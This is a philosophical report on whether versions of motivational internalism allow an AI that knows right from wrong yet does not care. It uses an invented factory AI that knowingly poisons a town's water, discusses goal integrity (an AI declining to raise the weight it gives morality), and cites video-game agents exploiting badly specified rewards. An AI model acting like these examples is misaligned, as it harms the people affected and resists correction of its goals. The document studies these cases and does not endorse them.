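# Strong, Defeasible and Rationality-Conditional Internalism, and Whether Each Allows an AI That Knows Right from Wrong and Does Not Care

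## What it would be for an AI to know right from wrong and not care

Motivational internalism is the view that moral judgement is necessarily connected with motivation. If it is true, anyone who really judges that she ought to keep a promise must have some inclination to keep it. Externalism is the denial of this view. Externalists hold that people are usually motivated by their moral judgements, but that someone could make such a judgement without being motivated by it. The dispute belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral judgements are rather than which acts are wrong.

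For most of its history the dispute over internalism has concerned human beings, but it also bears on the familiar worry that an artificial intelligence could answer moral questions correctly, pursue its goals competently, and give moral considerations no weight in what it does. Such a system is called an unmoved AI here. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, seems to allow for one. Internalism seems to limit this possibility, because if knowing right from wrong brings motivation with it, an AI without the motivation also lacks the knowledge. Whether internalism has this consequence depends on the version, and philosophers have defended several.

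### Judgement, motivation and necessity

Faraci and McPherson (2016), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, retell an example from the philosopher Michael Smith that shows why people suspect a link between moral judgment and motivation. Smith is unsure whether to give to famine relief, and a friend persuades him that he should. A charity collector then knocks on his door. The friend would expect Smith to give, and if he didn't, would look for a special explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. Nobody would be puzzled by his not giving if he had only come to believe that handing over money is a way of contributing, or that etiquette calls for a donation.

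The same pattern appears over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) says that when a person stops thinking one act right and starts thinking another right, her motivation ordinarily changes to match. Most people on both sides accept this, although the philosopher David Copp has doubted that the pattern is as reliable as his colleagues suppose. The two sides disagree about whether the pattern could fail to hold.

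A moral judgement, in this debate, is the state of mind of holding that an act is right, wrong or required. This differs from saying so, and *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) sets aside any claim that moral speech must come with motivation. The difference matters more for AI than for people, because language models learn to produce sentences that sound like moral judgements whether or not those sentences express any such state. Judging also differs from wondering or supposing. If someone merely wonders whether she ought to stop eating meat, we have no reason to expect her to change what she buys. The judgements at issue are mostly first-personal, of the form "I ought to do this", so an AI's opinions about how other agents should behave are a side matter.

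Motivation is a state that disposes an agent to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation*, Stephen Darwall, who coined the term "judgment internalism", stated the thesis as follows: a judgement is genuinely of the relevant kind only if the person who makes it is disposed to act on it. This definition doesn't mention feelings. A disposition can also exist without being exercised, as a vase in a padded box is still fragile, so an agent's failure to act doesn't by itself prove that it lacks motivation.

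The word "necessarily" makes internalism a much stronger claim than the observation that people tend to do what they think right. Internalists usually mean that the concept of a moral judgement rules out making one without being moved by it. A single possible exception would therefore refute a version that allows none, even if no such person had ever lived. This is why so much of the literature concerns the amoralist, a person who appears to make moral judgements and is not moved by them. Externalists can grant that the link between judgement and motivation is very dependable. David Brink, a prominent externalist, suggests that it might rest on something like sympathy, which could be a deep but contingent fact about human beings. That explanation is worrying in the case of AI, because a machine need not share the human psychology on which the link depends.

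Motivational internalism concerns the motivation of someone who has made a moral judgement, whether or not the judgement is correct. It is easy to confuse with two other views. Moral rationalism holds that a moral obligation to act entails a reason to act. What Björklund and colleagues call internalism about reasons holds that having a reason to do something requires having a desire to do it, perhaps under idealised circumstances. Both views concern the obligations and reasons an agent actually has, whatever she thinks about them. An AI could therefore have an excellent reason to spare a town and no motivation to spare it, consistent with moral rationalism.

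### How much motivation, and under what conditions

Versions of internalism differ in two ways, and a philosopher can change her mind about one of them without touching the other.

One way internalist views differ is in how much motivation they say comes with a moral judgment. On J. L. Mackie's reading, Plato held the most demanding view, that anyone who knows the Form of the Good will pursue it despite any contrary inclination. This is why Plato thought philosopher-kings could hold unchecked power. Contemporary philosophers all seem to have given up such a strong claim. The internalism they discuss requires only some motivation, which other desires may outweigh. A man who thinks he ought to give to famine relief and is slightly inclined to, but spends the money on a holiday, is not a counterexample to this weaker view.

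Versions of internalism also differ over when the link between moral judgement and motivation must hold. Strong internalism says it must hold without conditions. Björklund and colleagues give a general form for the more cautious versions: necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she is at least somewhat motivated to do it *if she is C*. Defeasible internalism replaces C with "psychologically normal", and rationality-conditional internalism replaces it with "practically rational". Philosophers who think that anyone who properly sees what makes an act right will want to do it favour "morally perceptive". Community-based internalism doesn't quite fit this form, because it allows the motivation to be in the judge's own past or in the people around her.

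Faraci and McPherson show how a thesis can be strong in one of these two respects and weak in the other. What they call Simple Internalism is extremely strong in that it covers every possible judge, but weak in that a faint and easily outweighed motive satisfies it. They contrast it with Allan Gibbard's thesis that whoever judges that she ought to do something, and is "of one mind" about it, will try to do it. Gibbard's thesis requires more motivation, but only from judges who are of one mind.

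| | Some motivation is enough | The motivation must be decisive |
|---|---|---|
| **No exceptions** | Simple Internalism | Plato, as Mackie read him |
| **Only under a condition** | Defeasible and rationality-conditional internalism | Gibbard's thesis |

(Faraci and McPherson frame their versions around what a person ought to do overall, where the considerations need not be moral ones. The difference can matter: an AI might hold that poisoning a river is morally wrong and also that, everything considered, it ought to go ahead.)

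The literature uses "strong" and "weak" internalism in different senses. Brink, as quoted in Bartkowiak's *The Role of Internalism in Moral Theory*, calls internalism strong if it makes moral requirements a conclusive or overriding reason, and weak if it makes them merely a reason. (He is speaking of reasons, but the same contrast applies to motives.) In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), strong internalists think that a moral judgement always brings some motivation, even if self-interest then overrides it, so "strong" there means without exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records another traditional usage, in which strong internalism means that the judgement motivates by itself, without help from a separate desire, and weak internalism means only that judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. Much the same thesis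 is therefore called strong in the Routledge entry and weak in the Stanford one.

In this report, *strong internalism* is the view that, necessarily, whoever judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it, whatever her condition. It is strong because it allows no exceptions, though it requires only some motivation. Björklund and colleagues call it simple internalism. *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, by Eggers, calls it unconditional. Eggers observes that weaker forms now dominate the debate because most philosophers think this one ties judgement to motivation too tightly.

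### What motivation can mean in a machine

Few philosophers in this debate define motivation in terms of feeling, so we can't conclude that every AI is unmoved just because machines feel nothing. Many of them identify beliefs and desires by what those states do, and Faraci and McPherson explain the idea with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper goes round a grocery store with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he takes. Both lists may read "butter". The shopper uses his list to decide what to put in the cart, while the detective uses hers to record what is already there. If her list is wrong, she corrects the list, not the cart. On this view, a state that works like the shopper's list counts as motivation and one that works like the detective's counts as belief, whatever its owner is made of.

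Machines can have states of both sorts. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, notes that this function is "intrinsically motivating" in the sense that it determines the policy the agent learns, and so what the agent does. He doesn't conclude that such an agent makes moral judgements, but it does have something that plays the role of motivation, which is what matters for the present question.

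Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes moral intention from moral motivation. A moral intention is a plan-like state that commits an agent to a future course of action for a moral reason. Moral motivation is the set of "desires, drives, or normative impulses" that move an agent to act. Lu argues that each can occur without much of the other. A person may intend to keep a promise out of duty but have little desire to, or may feel compassion for homeless people without planning to help them. An AI could likewise intend to act morally without any of the feelings or desires that go with moral motivation in people. Lu concludes that we can require an AI to have moral intentions while remaining neutral between internalism and externalism.

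The distinction is useful, but it proves less than it may seem to. Lu's promise-keeper lacks *strong* moral motivation, while strong internalism requires only some moral motivation. It is also hard to say why a sense of duty should not count as one of Lu's normative impulses. More important for AI, an intention that steers behaviour already disposes the agent to act. An AI that forms moral intentions and carries them out therefore has moral motivation in the broad sense used here, however little it feels. Lu has described a machine that acts conscientiously with little or no feeling, whereas an unmoved AI would also lack moral intentions that steer its behaviour.

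### The factory case

An invented example makes it possible to hold these distinctions still. An AI runs a group of factories and must choose between two plans. Plan A makes 100 units and poisons a town's water. Plan B makes 90 and harms nobody. The AI is 99% confident that plan A is wrong and says so when anyone asks. It has no such doubts about plan B. It gives each plan a score,

score = units − *w* × (confidence that the plan is wrong),

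and carries out the plan with the higher score. The number *w* is the weight that its moral verdict has in its choices. Plan B always scores 90, since there is nothing to subtract.

| *w* | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | A |
| 5 | 95.05 | 90 | A |
| 20 | 80.2 | 90 | B |

The unmoved AI is the one with *w* = 0. Its confidence that a plan is wrong works purely like the detective's list. If its confidence that plan A is wrong falls from 99% to 1%, plan A still scores 100, so its choice can't follow a change of mind as human motivation ordinarily does. With *w* = 20, the AI avoids plan A while that confidence is above 50% and switches to plan A when it falls below.

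In the middle row, the AI with *w* = 5 also poisons the town, so an observer who saw only the outcome could not tell it from the unmoved one. Its moral verdict counts against plan A but is outweighed. That is enough for strong internalism, which requires only some motivation. The AI rejects plan A only if *w* exceeds 10/0.99, or about 10.1, and even then it may accept other wicked plans. With *w* = 20, an equally wicked plan that made 200 units would score 180.2 and be chosen. If output has no ceiling, no finite *w* yields the overriding motivation that Mackie found in Plato.

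The example assumes that the poisoning does not hurt the company through fines or lost workers. Otherwise an AI with *w* = 0 might choose plan B for the sake of output and appear conscientious. The example also assumes that the AI is sincere, meaning that it reports the same 99% that enters the formula. In practice, nobody writes *w* into a trained neural network as a separate number, so experimenters have to infer from the network's choices whether a moral verdict carries any weight.

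That leaves the question whether the AI's 99% is a moral judgement at all. There are grounds for doubt that have nothing to do with motivation. Sparks complains that people who work on machine ethics call any morally significant output a "moral judgment", down to a risk score or a diagnosis, and he reserves the term for judgements about what is right or good where those words don't merely stand in for some measurable quantity. If "wrong" in the AI's formula just meant "likely to make more than fifty people ill", its verdict would fail his test, because the AI could never ask whether making fifty people ill was really wrong. Lu asks for something more, that the system derive for itself the principles it should abide by, and denies that current language models can do this. (Lu's reason is partly that they work by predicting the next token, which sits a little awkwardly with a test that is supposed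 to concern what a system can do and not how it does it.)

If the factory AI passes these tests, it has worked out its own principles, can question them, and means by "wrong" whatever a thoughtful person means. The versions of internalism differ on whether a state with all these features can be a moral judgement when *w* is zero. An externalist will say that it can. A strong internalist must say that it can't, and that the AI only appears to judge. On the versions in between, the answer depends on further facts, such as whether *w* was ever above zero, whether the machine is working as it should, whether it is practically rational, and whose moral practice it learned its words from. The water is poisoned whichever answer is right, but the answers differ on whether the AI knew that it was doing wrong.

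The first kind of evidence comes from thought experiments about people and machines, because a single clearly possible exception would refute a version of internalism that allows none. The rest comes from surveys of philosophers and the public, clinical studies of psychopathy and brain injury, and experiments on AI systems. Each of these bears less directly on whether moral judgment is necessarily connected to motivation.

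## The strong version, on which whoever judges is moved

Write φ for any act, such as keeping a promise. Strong internalism then fits on one line:

> □∀S∀φ (J(S, φ) → M(S, φ))

The box means "necessarily", J(S, φ) means that S judges that she morally ought to φ, and M(S, φ) means that S has some motivation to φ. The formula sets no conditions on S's health, her rationality or the people around her. Its contrapositive matters more for machines. If S has no motivation at all to φ, then S does not judge that she morally ought to. The conditional runs only one way, so a strong internalist can accept that someone may want to give to famine relief without thinking that she ought to.

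Few philosophers defend the thesis in this form. Lenman, in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, calls the unqualified claim that moral judgements motivate "simply false" and turns to a version with exceptions. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, thinks that internalists gave up the original version too early. Eggers agrees with her, mainly because critics tend to attack something stronger than the thesis claims.

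### Sincerity and deliberation

Bromwich's example is a friend who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you convince him that he morally ought to. He then tells you he is going home to bed. He says he agrees that he ought to vote, but he doesn't see why that gives him any motive to do it. Most of us would be baffled and start to wonder whether he had meant it when he agreed.

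That reaction is some evidence for strong internalism, but an externalist can explain it too. If a man tells us that his house is on fire and carries on reading the paper, we also doubt that he means it. Yet nobody thinks that the concept of believing your house is on fire includes wanting to put it out. People nearly always care about their houses, so a lack of concern is a good sign of a lack of belief. The externalist can say the same about morality. (Bromwich accepts that examples like hers are "far from decisive".)

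Another consideration is the role of moral conclusions in deliberation. As Björklund and colleagues describe it, someone who concludes that an act would be morally wrong typically stops considering it, and someone who concludes that she morally ought to do it typically decides to do it. Other conclusions don't work like this. If I conclude that a route is scenic, I still have to decide whether scenery matters to me today. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson made this influence on decisions a test for any account of the word "good", saying that goodness must be "magnetic" (quoted in Johnson 2001). But the pattern in deliberation is only typical, so it doesn't establish strong internalism, which is a claim about every possible case.

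Eggers tries to get closer to that with a thought experiment adapted from Hume. A man, M, thinks lying is wrong and has to choose between world A, where people are honest with each other, and world B, where they often lie. M won't live in either world, nobody will witness his choice, he feels no compassion for anyone, and he has no prior desire to do what is right. Eggers argues that externalists must predict that M can't choose, because he has no desire that favors either world. It seems more plausible that he will pick world A simply because he thinks it morally better.

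This is a better test than the voting case, since it removes the other motives that might hide a weak moral one. I'm less sure that it favours internalism as much as Eggers thinks. Many readers will find it hard to imagine someone who sincerely thinks lying is wrong without also imagining that the person has some desire to do right. If they imagine that M cares even a little about honesty, they'll predict world A for a reason that any externalist would accept.

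### The Humean argument

Much of the interest in strong internalism comes from an argument that uses it as a premise. The conclusion is non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are not beliefs but something more like desires, approvals or plans. (Cognitivists hold that they are beliefs.) The argument has its origin in Hume's writing, though Björklund and colleagues note that it may not be Hume's own. It goes like this:

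1. Necessarily, whoever judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it.
2. Beliefs are inert: a belief leads to action only together with a desire, and a person could have the belief without that desire.
3. So a moral judgement can't consist in a belief alone.
4. What a belief lacks, on this picture, is a desire-like state. So moral judgements are at least partly desire-like.

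The first premise is strong internalism. The second is the Humean theory of motivation, on which a belief motivates action only together with a desire. For example, someone who believes a charity collector is at the door won't go to find her purse unless she also wants to give, be polite, or get rid of him.

Cognitivists most often reject the first premise and become externalists. Others reject the second and say that some beliefs can motivate on their own. A third response, which Björklund and colleagues credit mainly to Jon Tresan, accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. A planet necessarily orbits a star because we don't call a body a planet unless it orbits one, not because its inner nature forces it into orbit. Similarly, a state might count as a moral judgement only when motivation accompanies it, even if it is an ordinary belief that cannot motivate on its own.

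These options give different accounts of the AI that runs the factories. That AI is 99% confident that plan A, which poisons a town's water, is wrong. For a non-cognitivist, this confidence is probably not a moral judgement, because it is a belief. If anything in the machine is a moral judgement, it has to involve the weight *w*, which turns the confidence into motivation against the plan. On Tresan's approach, the confidence can be a moral judgement, but only if motivation accompanies it. Two machines could have the same 99% confidence, and it would be a moral judgement in the machine with *w* = 20 but not in the one with *w* = 0.

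### Brink's amoralist and Svavarsdóttir's Patrick

The standard objection is that amoralists seem possible. David Brink pressed it in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), which Lenman calls the most significant recent defence of externalism. Brink's amoralist agrees that morality requires something of him and remains unmoved. He asks why he should care, which seems to be a real question. If strong internalism is true, he can't exist, even in imagination, because anyone who agrees that morality requires something of them already cares a little. Brink thinks this dismisses a challenge that ought to be answered.

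Internalists can reply that the absence of motivation is what's in dispute, so nobody is entitled to assume it in an example. Eggers makes a version of this point about examples in which a person acts against her own moral judgement. Her action shows which motive was strongest, but not whether she also had a weaker moral motive. It doesn't help much if she reports having no such motive, since people are unreliable at reporting weak inclinations they didn't act on.

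Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's argument in her 1999 paper "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" doesn't depend on stipulating anyone's mental states. She describes a man called Patrick, who could help a politically persecuted stranger at no apparent risk to himself. Virginia, who has risked her own social position for such a stranger, urges him to help. He says wearily that he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. When she tells him that he has a moral obligation, he readily agrees but still can't be bothered. He explains that the trouble or risk of helping isn't what stops him. He just doesn't care about such things, and later he shows no regret.

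All of this is observable behaviour, which internalists and externalists can both accept. Svavarsdóttir's argument, as Wallace (2001) and Bromwich report it, then runs as follows:

1. There are several possible explanations. Patrick may be insincere. He may have a moral motive that something else outweighs. Or he may judge that he ought to help and have no motivation to do it.
2. In an empirical inquiry, anyone who rules out an explanation that isn't obviously defective owes a reason for doing so.
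3. Internalists rule out the third explanation whatever else we might learn about Patrick. Externalists can leave all three open.
4. So internalists owe a reason, and "moral judgements necessarily motivate" can't be it, because that is the claim in dispute.

Wallace is persuaded by the argument against the strong version. An internalist has to insist that Patrick has some tendency to help, "however minute and indiscernible", and it is hard to see what could justify that. In a reply to her commentators, Svavarsdóttir (2001) says her main aim is to undermine internalism as a constraint on accounts of moral judgement. If she succeeds, philosophers can't reject a theory merely because it allows for someone like Patrick, and the first premise of the Humean argument needs its own defence.

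Bromwich answers with the case of Patrick's twin sister, Patricia, who hears the same appeal, agrees that she has an obligation, and joins Virginia in helping. Bromwich says an internalist can accept either that Patricia's judgement motivated her by itself or that a separate desire to be moral did. An externalist has to exclude the first explanation, since externalists deny that judgements necessarily motivate. So in this case the burden of proof falls on the externalist, and Svavarsdóttir got her result by choosing a convenient example.

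I don't think the two cases are on a par. The externalist agrees that Patricia judged and was moved. She rejects only the further claim that Patricia *couldn't* have judged without being moved, and that claim isn't needed to explain Patricia's behaviour. But in Patrick's case, the internalist rules out an account of what is actually happening in him.

*Svavarsdóttir's Burden* (2012) contains a more promising reply. It accepts the principle about empirical inquiry but argues that Svavarsdóttir misapplies it, because the two sides carry an equal burden once we separate the conceptual from the empirical parts of each explanation. An internalist could develop this reply by conceding all the psychology. She grants that Patrick has some state that leads him to use the word "obligation" correctly, and that he has no motivation to help. She only declines to call the state a moral judgement. She then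 rules out no empirical hypothesis, so she has no special burden. But her thesis now places no limit on what Patrick or a machine might be like.

### Do amoralists really judge?

Internalists who deny that the amoralist makes real moral judgements need to say what is wrong with his apparent ones. R. M. Hare answered that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When such a person says that an act is wrong, he means that other people call it wrong. Svavarsdóttir replies that this isn't the natural way to understand a cynic like Patrick, who seems to agree with Virginia and not merely to report her opinion.

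Hare's suggestion is more plausible when the speaker is a language model, which learned the word "wrong" from a huge number of sentences in which people call things wrong. But someone who uses "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong" can't consistently say that an act is wrong although everybody approves of it. A system that can say this, defend it, and apply the same idea to new cases is not just reporting usage. The factory AI, as described, works out its own principles and can question them, so it could do all three.

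Bromwich argues that applying a word correctly isn't enough for understanding it, whereas externalists assume that an amoralist understands "right" because he applies it to the right things. She borrows an example from Tyler Burge. Albert picks out sofas as reliably as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious artefacts, that most of them would collapse under any considerable weight, and that our memories of people sitting on them are largely a delusion. He applies the word correctly but doesn't understand what a sofa is. Perhaps an amoralist can likewise apply "right" correctly without understanding it.

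The example does show that correct application does not guarantee understanding. But, as Bromwich acknowledges, Albert's bizarre remarks about sofas reveal that he does not understand, whereas an amoralist may say only sensible things about morality. The amoralist lacks only the tendency to act. Bromwich says internalists can draw on other views they hold to explain why that is a failure to *judge*. A non-cognitivist can say that moral judgements are desire-like, so without the motivation there is no judgement. A cognitivist who rejects the Humean theory can say that moral beliefs motivate by their nature, so someone who is not motivated has no moral belief.

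That avoids begging the question against the externalist, but it creates a problem that Bromwich doesn't mention. An internalist who relies on non-cognitivism to deny that the amoralist makes moral judgements can't then use internalism as an independent reason for accepting non-cognitivism, because her defence of internalism already assumes it.

So the conceptual case is roughly a stalemate. Defenders of strong internalism can keep the view if they accept that every apparent amoralist either has a hidden motive or isn't making a moral judgment.

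### What the thesis rules out in the factory

Suppose strong internalism is true, and consider two descriptions of the AI with *w* = 0.

- It judges that plan A is morally wrong, and this judgement doesn't move it at all.
- It answers every moral question correctly, including the question about plan A, and these answers don't move it at all.

Strong internalism rules out an AI that makes moral judgements and is unmoved by them, but it allows one that gives correct moral verdicts and is unmoved. Such an AI could give correct advice about poisoning rivers and then poison one, though we couldn't call its verdict a judgement. Strong internalism therefore gives no reason to think that a machine would be safe because it was clever enough to pass an ethics examination.

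The thesis only weakly constrains an AI that really judges, because it requires just *some* motivation. The AI rejects plan A only when *w* exceeds about 10.1, where the moral penalty outweighs the ten extra units.

| *w* | Some moral motivation? | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 100 | 90 | A |
| 0.01 | Yes | 99.9901 | 90 | A |
| 10 | Yes | 90.1 | 90 | A |
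| 10.2 | Yes | 89.902 | 90 | B |

An AI with *w* = 0.01 satisfies strong internalism, which requires only that *w* be above zero. Its moral verdict counts against plan A, but saving the town would take a *w* above about 10.1, roughly a thousand times as much. This AI would poison the water for any gain larger than 0.0099 of a unit.

Eggers's thought experiment shows when the AIs in the first two rows would behave differently. If both plans make exactly 100 units, the AI with *w* = 0.01 chooses the harmless plan every time, while the AI with *w* = 0 is indifferent and, if it breaks ties at random, chooses it half the time. We can hardly ever be sure that a person has no competing motives, which is why Eggers thinks that no experiment could refute strong internalism as a psychological claim. In an AI this simple, we could remove competing motives by setting two numbers equal. But a motive that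 affects choices only when nothing else is at stake offers very little protection.

### Häggström's argument

Strong internalism might still have more force in combination with other views, as the mathematician Olle Häggström has set out. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he examined moral realism as one of four challenges to the standard theory of what an advanced AI would want, and judged the criticisms "far from conclusive". He restated the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), replying to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who had suggested that a superintelligence able to reason about ethics would abandon a monstrous goal.

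Häggström grants that such an AI might well recognise that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, or reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering. But its likely reaction, he thinks, would be "Yes, but so what", because its goal is something else. To get from recognition to action we would need three things:

1. *Moral realism*: there is an objectively true morality.
2. *Knowability*: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is. (Häggström calls this a kind of moral cognitivism. It is a stronger claim than the cognitivism in the Humean argument.)
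3. *Internalism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows the true morality acts in accordance with it.

If all three hold, a superintelligence that started out wanting paperclips would end up doing what is right. Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves a probability above zero.

The third item is much stronger than strong internalism. Häggström's internalism "compels" the agent to act, so it resembles the view Mackie attributed to Plato, which contemporary internalists have given up. If we replace it with the thesis philosophers actually defend, the argument shows only that a superintelligence would be *somewhat* motivated to act morally. It could have *w* = 0.01 and keep making paperclips. The argument needs a further premise, that moral motivation in a very intelligent agent outweighs everything else, and strong internalism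 gives us no reason to believe that.

Häggström's account of goal integrity suggests that the AI would not give morality more weight after reflecting on its goals. An AI considering whether to change its goal has to evaluate the change by the goal it has now. Suppose the factory AI with *w* = 0 considers resetting *w* to 20. It would then choose plan B and make 90 units instead of 100. Since it counts only units, it leaves *w* at 0. Even if it firmly concluded that it ought to care more about the town, that conclusion would have zero weight in this calculation. There are odd exceptions, such as Häggström's example of a more powerful AI that offers a paperclip maximiser a mountain of paperclips in exchange for changing its goal.

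He also sees a weakness in this reasoning, which assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal unrelated to morality. If the Tall Order is true, that assumption is false, so using it to refute the Tall Order is somewhat circular. That seems right to me. Goal integrity explains how an unmoved AI would stay unmoved, but it doesn't show that there could be such an AI.

(Even a successful argument would promise a moral superintelligence, which may not be the same as a safe one. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. An AI that acted on it would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be that.)

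### Dung's reply, and what is left of the argument

In his 2024 paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung takes up Häggström's argument. He points out that it fails immediately on the weaker versions of internalism, because a superintelligence may not meet their conditions. He therefore grants strong internalism to make his own task harder.

He replies that the argument rests on mistaking a claim about our concepts for a claim about causes. Internalism states what has to be true before we can say that someone has made a moral judgement. It doesn't predict that the judgement, once formed, will produce a motive. Strong internalists don't usually deny that there could be a professor of moral philosophy with an excellent theoretical grasp of the subject and no inclination to behave morally, but they deny that she genuinely judges that she ought to. An AI could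 also say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. If strong internalism is true, the AI's statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

I think Dung's conclusion is right, although a defender of Häggström's argument could reply that it is still valid. If every superintelligence knows the moral truth, and anyone who knows it is motivated to act on it, then every superintelligence is motivated to act on it. Dung's unmoved AI is a counterexample only if one of these premises is false, so we need to determine which one.

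The argument that every superintelligence would know the moral truth, and would therefore be motivated by it, looks good only if "know" changes meaning between the premises. If knowing the moral truth means being able to find and defend the correct answers, a superintelligence plausibly would know it, since a better reasoner should do better in ethics as elsewhere. But no internalist need accept that knowing in this sense brings motivation. If knowing instead requires a genuine moral judgement, in the strong internalist's sense, then it does bring some motivation. However, we can no longer infer from a superintelligence's intelligence that it has such knowledge, because the claim that every superintelligence has it includes the claim that every superintelligence has moral motivation, which the argument was meant to establish.

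*Against Coercion* (2026) has a similar gap. It argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. If being a genuine moral agent includes being moved by moral truths, this is unsurprising, and an unmoved AI is not a genuine moral agent. If it doesn't include that, we still need a reason to expect alignment.

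The gap would close if we had evidence that no system could become very good at answering moral questions without coming to care about the answers. Dung discusses such a suggestion from Peter Railton, who thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, moral sensitivity might be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without damaging its intelligence. This is a claim about how minds learn, and it could be true even if internalism is false.

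Dung offers some evidence on the other side. In standard reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the reward, and a system can become excellent at maximising more or less any reward function. Video-game agents have become very skilled at exploiting badly specified rewards, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely to collect points. This supports the general claim that skill and goals are independent. It bears less directly on Railton's suggestion, because circling for points requires no moral discernment, and Dung leaves open whether just any reward could train the abilities needed for a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

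### McDowell and incomplete knowledge

John McDowell's view, from two papers of the late 1970s, is the most serious attempt to make moral knowledge itself do the motivating. As Björklund and colleagues present it, someone with enough moral discernment will not only see what is right but also be motivated to do it. Formally this is a conditional version, with "morally perceptive" as the condition. It leaves room for a man who accepts that he ought to visit a sick aunt and feels no inclination to go. He has the right opinion, but he doesn't see her situation as a kind nephew would. For someone who does see it fully, the connection with motivation has no further exceptions. McDowell must therefore reject the second premise of the Humean argument, since the perception is a way of grasping how things are and also moves the person who has it. (Philosophers sometimes call such a state a "besire".)

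His view also involves more than a little motivation. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), McDowell held that for a virtuous person the moral consideration *silences* the attractions of acting badly rather than outweighing them, so that they no longer count as reasons at all. No value of *w* represents this in the factory example, because the AI would have to drop plan A before scoring it, however many extra units the plan would produce. If a superintelligence had to see moral facts in this way, Häggström's argument would have the internalism it depends on.

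But must an AI that knows right from wrong see them in this way? McDowell's defenders can say that the unmoved AI's knowledge is incomplete, but whether that rules the AI out depends on what they think is missing. If only the motivation is missing, "incomplete knowledge" is another name for *w* = 0. They have then redescribed the AI without ruling it out, since it has the same confidence, gives the same answers and carries out the same plan.

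They might mean the more ambitious claim that an agent who isn't moved will sooner or later get the answers wrong. McDowell gives some reason to expect this. He denied that any set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows, so an outsider following rules would make mistakes in new cases. The unmoved AI might also fail to notice moral questions nobody has asked it. If its verdicts have no effect on its choices, it gains nothing by forming them unprompted. For example, it could answer perfectly when asked about the town's water but never consider the village downstream.

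On this reading the view makes a prediction, which someone could test by comparing an AI's answers in unfamiliar cases with those of good and perceptive people. The prediction may well be false, because a system that learns from examples isn't limited to a rulebook, and its makers could train it to look for moral questions without making it care about the answers. Unless motivation turns out to be necessary for getting the answers right, McDowell's view allows for the unmoved AI and denies only that it fully sees what it is doing.

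## Versions with exceptions for abnormal minds

Many internalists moved to defeasible internalism, which applies only to agents in a normal psychological condition, because strong internalism seems wrong about some people who are unwell.

In 1979, Michael Stocker pointed out that a person who is apathetic or in despair often "sees all the good to be won or saved" but lacks the will or strength to pursue it (quoted in Swartzer 2015, *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*). Alfred Mele later imagined a woman, Eve, who becomes severely depressed after losing her spouse and children. She still thinks she ought to look after her sick uncle, but she has no motivation to do it.

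Eve still seems to hold her moral judgement. She hasn't reconsidered what she owes her uncle, and if she recovers, nobody will have to persuade her again. The same goes for briefer lapses. Bedke (2008), in *Moral judgment purposivism*, mentions a normally virtuous person whose moral judgement fails to move her on a single occasion. Strong internalists have to say she was insincere that day or only reporting other people's opinions, explanations Bedke finds "quite desperate".

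Eggers resists the exceptions. Sharadin (2015), in *Motivational Internalism*, notes that being motivated "to some extent" is a weak requirement, and a depressed person may still meet it. Michael Cholbi also resists the exceptions in *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011), arguing that only the actual clinical disorder could supply a credible counterexample and that depressed people don't in fact supply one. Swartzer mentions some of the evidence, which suggests that depressed people mainly lose the motivation to look after their own interests and keep more of their moral motivation. That may show that no real person is like Eve, but it doesn't show that Eve is impossible, and a claim about what the concept of moral judgement allows must also hold for imaginary people.

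### Outweighed, blocked and absent motivation

Philosophers call moral motivation "defeasible" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first sense, a stronger motive can outweigh it. In Bedke's example, you have promised to meet a colleague for lunch, and a car hits you on the way. You now care more about your injuries than about lunch, but you may still be motivated to keep the promise, and nothing is wrong with you as a moral judge. Strong internalism already allows for this. In the second sense, the motivation can be missing, as it seems to be in Eve. Only the second sense requires an exception, and *defeasible internalism* here means the view that makes that exception.

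Motivation can be missing in two ways, and the factory AI can illustrate the difference. As before, *w* is the weight of the AI's moral verdict against plan A, which poisons the town's water. A second number, *d*, represents the AI's general drive. The AI multiplies every plan's score by *d* and starts the higher-scoring plan only if the result is above 50.

| Moral motivation | *w* | *d* | Plan A | Plan B | What the AI does | What it does once *d* is 1 |
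|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | 5 | 1 | 95.05 | 90 | A | A |
| Faint | 20 | 0.1 | 8.02 | 9 | nothing | B |
| Blocked | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | B |
| Absent | 0 | 1 | 100 | 90 | A | A |
| Absent, with no drive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | A |

A depressed person might fit any of the three rows where the AI does nothing, and we can't tell which from her inactivity. We would have to see what she does when her drive returns. Eggers can say that real depression is always like the second row, while defenders of exceptions say it could be like the third.

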